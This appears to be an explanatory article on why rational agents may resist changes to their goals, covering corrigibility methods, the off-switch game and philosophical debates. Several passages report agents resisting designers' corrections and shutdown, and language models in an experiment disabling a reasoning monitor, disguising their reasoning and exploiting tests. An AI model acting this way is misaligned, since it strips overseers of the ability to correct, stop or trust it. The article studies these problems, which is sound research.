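| B, then A | 0 | 0 |
| B, then B | 1 | 1 |

An ignorant agent starts with A, expecting to choose A again and get 10. After its goal changes, it chooses B instead and ends up with −1 by its original goal. A realistic agent foresees this and starts with B, which gets it 1. The ignorant agent corresponds to the naive agent from Ulysses' voyage, and the realistic agent to the sophisticated one. A hedonistic agent also starts with A, but it does so because it expects to get 10 by the new goal.

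The realistic agent would get 10 if nobody changed its goal, so it would give up to 9 to prevent the change, whether the change was vandalism or a designer's correction of a mistake. Everitt and colleagues also conclude that a realistic agent will resist designers who try to correct its utility function. They present this as a consequence of how the agent values its future, not as a theorem, because in their model only the agent can make changes.

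The agent may also stop its own learning. Some designers want an agent to start with a rough utility function and improve it through experience. If this changes the utility function itself, a realistic agent would rather keep the rough version, because it judges the future by its current utility function, so it will want to rewrite itself as an agent that does not learn.

Exploration creates a similar problem. An agent that always does what looks best may never discover that its beliefs about the world are wrong, so designers sometimes make it act at random. Suppose the chess agent must play a random move one time in ten and expects to earn nothing on those moves. It then values its future at 4.5 instead of 5, so it would give up to 0.5 to remove the requirement.

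### Goals built to accept updates

Making the agent unsure of its goal can avoid the conflict. In the off-switch game, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues published in 2017, the agent wants whatever a human wants but does not know exactly what that is. Suppose its plan is equally likely to be worth 6 or −4 to the human, who knows which and can switch the agent off. If the agent disables the switch, its plan is worth 1 on average. If it leaves the switch alone, the human will stop the plan only when it is bad, so the average rises to 3. The agent values the switch for the same reason that someone unsure of tomorrow's tastes values a longer menu. When the human switches it off, the agent learns something about its goal, but the goal does not change.

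This works only if the agent is already trying to serve the human. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2026) describes a method for making almost any goal corrigible. Hudson calls a goal corrigible if it gives the agent no reason to avoid updates, including shutdown, that arrive through approved channels.

In Hudson's example, an agent wants to reach a target but must cross a tile that may trigger a shutdown request. A button off the direct route disables the tile. Suppose reaching the target directly is worth 10, the detour to the button reduces this to 8, and the tile triggers a request half the time. The agent's best option is to go straight to the target and refuse any request. If its designers make refusal impossible, the direct route is worth only 5 on average, so the agent goes to the button. If they offer a large reward for shutting down, the agent may walk back and forth over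 the tile until it gets a request.

The transformation takes three steps.

1. Give the agent a free way to refuse updates. It then has no reason to pay for any other way of avoiding them, such as the detour.
2. Make the agent care only about its immediate reward, and set the reward for each action equal to the long-run value that the action would have under the original goal *if the agent refused updates*. It gets this reward whether or not it actually refuses.
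3. Add a small bonus for accepting updates.

| Action | Value under the original goal | Reward after the transformation, with a bonus of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct route, refuse | 10 | 10 |
| Direct route, accept | 5 | 11 |
| Button first, refuse | 8 | 8 |
| Button first, accept | 8 | 9 |

The transformed agent takes the direct route and accepts a request if one comes. In Everitt and colleagues' terms, it treats approved updates as an ignorant agent would, valuing its actions as though those updates would never alter its behaviour. But it is realistic about other changes. If somebody tries to alter its goal through a channel its designers have not approved, the predicted loss lowers the reward for allowing the change.

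Hudson proves that the transformed goal is corrigible as long as the original goal places no value on the agent's keeping that goal. Until the first request arrives, the agent also does as well by its original goal as it would have without the transformation. This second result requires that the world respond only to the agent's actions, not to its goal, but Hudson notes that people might cooperate more readily with an agent that accepts updates. The agent receives the reward after choosing an action but before carrying it out, so it cannot raise that reward by tampering with its goal or with the system that evaluates it.

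The method has some gaps. If the agent loses nothing by preventing updates, nothing in its new goal discourages it from doing so, so designers have to make sure that it always loses something by interfering. The agent may also block an update by accident, or do serious harm before anyone asks it to stop. To make the agent build only corrigible successors, Hudson adds a penalty for creating others, but assumes that the designers already know which actions would do that. Even if the agent accepts updates, its safety depends on the people who control the approved channels.

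Hudson tested the idea on small neural networks in a simulated grid with one approved and one unapproved shutdown tile. Each tile triggered 90% of the time. With both tiles active, networks trained on the transformed goal accepted the approved shutdown in 89% of 64 training runs. Networks trained in four other ways accepted it in fewer than 10% of runs. Those that could not refuse a request never accepted one, and in 62.5% of runs they pressed the button that disabled the approved tile.

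In a further experiment, Hudson gave three language models coding problems that they could pass only by exploiting the tests, and varied only their instructions. Hudson warned the models that a monitor would read their reasoning and shut them down if it caught them planning to cheat. When the instructions mentioned that they could disable the monitor, the models did so 73% of the time. When the instructions also described their goal in its transformed version, the figure fell to 1%, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from about 17% to 0.1%. This shows that the models followed a description of the goal, not that they had acquired it. They still exploited the tests about 92% of the time, as expected, because the transformation changes only how an agent responds to correction.

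## Whether a rational agent must keep its goals

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) calls the tendency of advanced AI systems to protect their goals a "drive", meaning that it will be present unless someone counteracts it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later listed goal preservation among the instrumental goals that are useful for a wide range of final goals. Some philosophers now doubt that rationality requires an agent to keep its goals.

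### The argument for keeping a goal

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) illustrates the argument with an agent that wants as many paperclips as possible. If somebody makes it want as few as possible, there will probably be fewer paperclips.

1. The agent chooses whatever it expects to serve its goal best.
2. Its later choices will serve whatever goal it has later.
3. If its goal changes, its later choices will therefore probably do less for its present goal.
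4. So it expects to serve its present goal better by keeping it.
5. So it will keep the goal, unless that costs more, by the present goal, than it is worth.

In the first step, "its goal" must mean the goal the agent has when it chooses, and the agent must judge everything that will happen by that goal, including what happens after it no longer has the goal. A hedonistic agent instead judges each outcome by the goal it will have at the time. It might be indifferent between a future where it likes paperclips and there are many, and one where it dislikes them and there are few.

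Tarsney's framework assumes that an agent has one utility function over final outcomes and values each future situation as if its later choices will maximise that same function. The proof for temporal lotteries and the theorem on realistic agents also use the present self's standards to evaluate an altered self.

The fifth step allows exceptions, so the stronger version of the conclusion reported in *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* goes too far. In that version, an agent devoted to maximising a utility function will never choose an act that it predicts will alter the function. According to Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), which describes Omohundro's argument, a chess robot would resist a change that made it play checkers too, since it would then play less chess. But a very poor system might accept payment to promote a marketer's products,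 and a defeated one might agree to give up some of its goals to avoid destruction.

Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* (2024) describes a case in which an agent can serve its goal only by letting that goal change. The agent wants to press the left of two buttons as often as possible. Pressing the left button makes it want only to press the right one, and pressing the right button makes it want only to press the left one. With ten presses, an agent that follows its changing desires alternates between the buttons and presses the left one five times. An agent determined to keep its original desire can never press the left button.

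### The timing problem

In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) accept that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it, but they deny that an agent is irrational if it drops the goal. They distinguish means-rationality, which is taking suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for good reasons. Omohundro and Bostrom can appeal only to means-rationality, because their argument is supposed to cover agents with any ends.

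In a simplified version of one of the paper's examples, Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. On the first day she paints, but she doesn't press a button that would preserve her goal, even though she knows that she will otherwise lose the goal and never finish the wall. On the second day she no longer has the goal, so means-rationality doesn't require her to paint, and she doesn't. Southan and colleagues conclude that she never fails to take a required means to a goal she has at the time.

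Way's *Defending the Wide-Scope Approach to Instrumental Reason* defends the view that a rational person must either intend the means they believe necessary to an end or not intend the end. On this view, someone who gives up the end complies just as fully as someone who intends the means, which makes it easier to accept that a rational agent may abandon a goal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality* points out that a person could also comply by giving up the belief that the means is necessary. Critics object that these ways of complying do not seem equally rational.

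Even this view does not settle Marian's case. If she gave up her goal when she decided not to press the button, she would comply throughout. But she keeps the goal for the rest of the day, and during that time she wants a blue wall, knows she must press the button to get one, and does not press it.

### Was Marian irrational on the first day?

Critics say that Marian is irrational at this point, which Southan and colleagues call the delay objection. They agree that an agent normally shouldn't deprive its later self of something it will need. For example, Marian would be irrational to throw away her brushes on the first evening if she expected to want them in the morning. But they think the goal itself is an exception, because she cannot fail through having abandoned it until she has done so, and by then it is no longer her goal.

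The critics reply that an agent is means-irrational if she doesn't take the necessary means to her goal, whether or not she then fails to achieve it. A patient who wants to recover and refuses the only medicine she thinks will work is irrational when she refuses it, even if something else kills her before the illness could. On this account, Marian has already made her mistake on the first day, whatever she wants on the second.

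Marian could also be irrational over the two days without being irrational on either, if the philosopher Sergio Tenenbaum is right that a person can be irrational over a period without being irrational at any moment in it. Andreou (2023) discusses this claim, though not in connection with the timing problem.

Decision theorists have a more direct reply, because they describe an agent's goal as a ranking of whole futures. Suppose Ronya's goal is to eat cake whenever someone offers it. She can drop this goal on Monday night, and a friend will offer her cake on Tuesday. Whether she has a reason to keep it depends on what she cares about on Monday.

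| What Ronya cares about on Monday | If she keeps the goal | If she drops it |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing cake as seldom as possible, ever | no refusals | one refusal |
| Refusing cake as seldom as possible while she has the goal | no refusals | no refusals |
| Eating as much cake as possible while she has the goal | one slice | none |
| Monday's cake only | no refusals | no refusals |

In the first row, Ronya ranks keeping the goal above dropping it on Monday night. If she drops it, she chooses the option she ranks lower at that moment, so she is irrational when she chooses. Southan and colleagues answer that an agent can judge the future by its present goal and still regard a failure as irrelevant if it will no longer have that goal when the failure occurs. On Tuesday, Ronya fails to meet a goal she no longer has.

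That answer describes the Ronya in the second row. Such an agent is possible, but its goal is unusual because the agent cares about refusals only while it still has that goal. Even a goal with this condition can give the agent a reason to keep it if the goal counts successes instead of failures, as in the third row.

Other critics think the timing problem matters mainly for agents that value only the present step. Suppose an agent has two ways to make ten paperclips today, and one of them also makes it want cakes tomorrow. The agent is indifferent if it counts only today's paperclips, but if it counts all the paperclips it will ever make, it chooses the way that leaves its goal unchanged. An agent that looks just two steps ahead will usually do the same, unless it would make as many paperclips at the second step with the new goal. For example, an agent that has run out of wire and cannot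 get more could swap goals while idle and lose nothing.

Southan and colleagues reply that it doesn't matter how far ahead the agent looks. They claim only that an agent would not be irrational for dropping its goals. They don't predict that any agent will do so, and they assume no particular utility function. In their view, the real disagreement is about what it means to have a goal.

The two sides seem to mean different things by "goal". Southan defines a goal as an end that an agent intends to bring about, and an agent is arguably not bound by an intention it has given up. A utility function also ranks futures in which the agent no longer has that utility function, and an agent that maximises expected utility must take those futures into account when it chooses. The timing problem therefore does not undermine theorems about such agents. It does show that the case for keeping a goal depends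 on more than taking the means to one's ends, because the agent must also care about what happens after the goal is gone.

People seem to have some desires they would keep and others they would rather lose. A comment on LessWrong's *To what degree do we have goals* contrasts wanting peace on earth with "wanting" heroin. The commenter would not press a button that removed the desire for peace, but would press one that removed a desire for heroin and consider the problem solved. Wars would continue after the desire for peace was gone, whereas removing the desire for heroin would leave no craving to satisfy.

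### An agent with randomly drawn desires

Gallow asks what we could expect of a rational agent if we knew nothing about its desires. For the agent, Sia, each way the world might turn out has a value, a number that measures how well it satisfies her. Someone who doesn't know these values treats them as random draws that meet three conditions. Every world has the same expected value, each world's value is as likely to be a given amount above that expected value as below it, and the values are independent of one another.

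Gallow proves that, under these assumptions, Sia is equally likely to prefer either act in a single choice between two. A bias appears when she will have another choice later. *Instrumental Convergence?*, a draft of the same paper, gives a small example in which Sia first decides whether to change her desires and then chooses between A and B. If she changes them, she will choose B.

```
FIRST CHOICE        SECOND CHOICE        WORLD

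keep desires  ----------  A  ----------  A with old desires
              \
               ---------  B  ----------  B with old desires

change desires  --------  B  ----------  B with new desires
```

Suppose first that Sia cares only whether she gets A or B. Then she never has a reason to change her desires. Half the time she will prefer A, so she will want to keep her desires. The other half she will prefer B, which she will get either way, so she will be indifferent.

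Suppose she may also care what her desires are. She compares the world in the last line with the better of the other two. If all three values come from the same distribution, each world is equally likely to be best, so she keeps her desires with probability 2/3. If the distributions differ in spread, Gallow's general results imply that the probability is still between 1/2 and 3/4.

Sia is biased toward keeping her desires because keeping them lets her take whichever of A and B she prefers, while changing them commits her to B. This bias depends on her being a sophisticated agent, who expects to act on her new desires. A resolute Sia could change her desires and still take A as planned. She could then reach two worlds whether she kept her desires or changed them, so by the same reasoning she would be equally likely to do either.

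Even with this bias, Sia will probably change her desires in some problems. Gallow calls a choice "biased" if she is more likely to make it than she would be if every option were equally likely. Suppose she can keep her desires or change them in ten different ways, with each change leading to a different world. There are then twelve possible worlds, and she can reach only two of them with her old desires, so she has a one in six chance of keeping them. That is more than the one in eleven chance she would have if all eleven options were equally likely, but she still has a five in six chance of changing them.

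Some critics object to the third assumption because an agent will presumably value similar worlds similarly. In the small example, valuing them similarly strengthens the bias. As the values of B with old desires and B with new desires get closer, the chance that Sia changes her desires falls from 1/3 towards 1/4, and she gains less when she does.

Gallow found two other biases, towards acts that leave less to chance and acts that leave more choices for later, but none towards survival or acquiring resources. Gallow concludes that these biases give at best weak support to Bostrom's claim that a superintelligent machine would lead to catastrophe by default. Sia tends not to want her desires changed, but this is different from wanting to continue having them, since an agent that dies loses its desires without changing them.

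### Paying to become more patient

Sia judges every future by the desires she starts with. Economists who study how people choose their own tastes have not always made that assumption. In *The Endogenous Determination of Time Preference*, published in 1997, Gary Becker and Casey Mulligan proposed that people spend time and money on becoming more patient, for example by learning to imagine their future pleasures more vividly. In a version with two dates, the person chooses how much to consume at each date, c₁ and c₂, and how much to spend on patience, S, to maximise

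```
u(c₁) + β(S) × u(c₂)
```

Spending more on S raises β, the weight on the later date. The formula uses the weight that the person will have *after* the spending, so the evaluation is based on her future preferences.

Suppose a woman has 100 to spend over two dates, earns no interest, and gets a utility of √c from consuming c. She gives the later date half the weight of the earlier one, so she plans to consume 80 now and 20 later. If she took a course that costs 5, she would weigh the dates equally and consume 47.5 at each.

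| Weight on the later date used to judge | Without the course | With the course |
|---|---|---|
| Her present weight, ½ | 11.18 | 10.34 |
| The weight she would have after the course, 1 | 13.42 | 13.78 |
| The weight each option would give her (Becker and Mulligan) | 11.18 | 13.78 |

Given the weight she now puts on later consumption, she would refuse the course even if it were free, because it would make her save more than she now wants to. Becker and Mulligan's formula makes the course look very attractive, with a gain of 2.60. But 2.24 of that gain comes from giving her original plan, 80 now and 20 later, a higher score, and only 0.37 comes from consuming differently (the parts don't add up exactly because of rounding).

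The higher score depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. Weights of 1 and ½ lead to the same saving as weights of 2/3 and 1/3, and weights of 1 and 1 lead to the same saving as ½ and ½. If the weights must always add up to 1, the third row changes to 7.45 without the course and 6.89 with it, and she refuses the course. Rescaling the weights cannot reverse the comparison in the first two rows, because it multiplies both figures in a row by the same number.

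The course can also make sense by the woman's present judgement. Becker and Mulligan thought that people give the future too little weight partly because they find it hard to imagine. Perhaps she already believes that both dates matter equally but cannot bring herself to act on it. In that case, the second row shows her present judgement, and she would pay up to 10 for the course. She would be paying for help against a present impulse, or a later self, that goes against what she thinks best.

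Becker and Mulligan used their model to argue that patience makes people wealthy and that wealth also makes people patient, since someone with more pleasure to look forward to gains more by caring about it. By the same logic, someone who expected a miserable future, with a utility below zero, would give something up to care about it less, because this would reduce the weight of the misery in the formula, though not the misery itself.

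### Choosing an outlook

*A Theory of Chosen Preferences* (Douglas Bernheim and three co-authors, 2021) models people who adopt worldviews that shape how they judge their experiences. When they evaluate a future outcome, they give some weight to their current worldview and some to the one they expect to have. The paper calls the trait that sets these weights "mindset flexibility".

For a simplified example, suppose a man's present outlook rates living in a city at 7 and living in a village at 4. He could adopt an outlook that prizes quiet and rates the village at 9 and the city at 3, and he would then move. Let f be the weight he gives to the outlook he will have. Keeping his present outlook is worth 7 to him, because he will stay in the city and both judgements agree. Changing it is worth

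```
(1 − f) × 4 + f × 9  =  4 + 5f
```

so he changes if f is above 0.6. With f at 0 he is like the realistic chess player, who judges everything by its present goal and keeps it. With f at 1 he is like the hedonistic one, who rewrites its goal to get a higher score.

For values in between, his choice again depends on the scale of the ratings. If he rated the village at 18 instead of 9 under the new outlook, he would change as soon as f was above about 0.21. If he could adopt an outlook under which the village's rating was as high as he liked, any flexibility would be enough. A theory of this kind therefore needs a limit on the outlooks a person can adopt and a way to compare ratings made under different outlooks.

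Once he has moved, he will not want to move back, because his new life is worth 9 to him and returning to his old outlook is worth 3 + 4f, which is at most 7. So if f is below 0.6, he wants to keep whichever outlook he has.

His flexibility also determines whether he would welcome someone else's attempt to change him. Suppose he learns that a persuasive friend will convert him to the quiet life. If f is 0.3, the prospect is worth 5.5, so he would give up as much as 1.5 to avoid the friend. If f is 0.8, it is worth 8, and he would give up as much as 1 to meet the friend.
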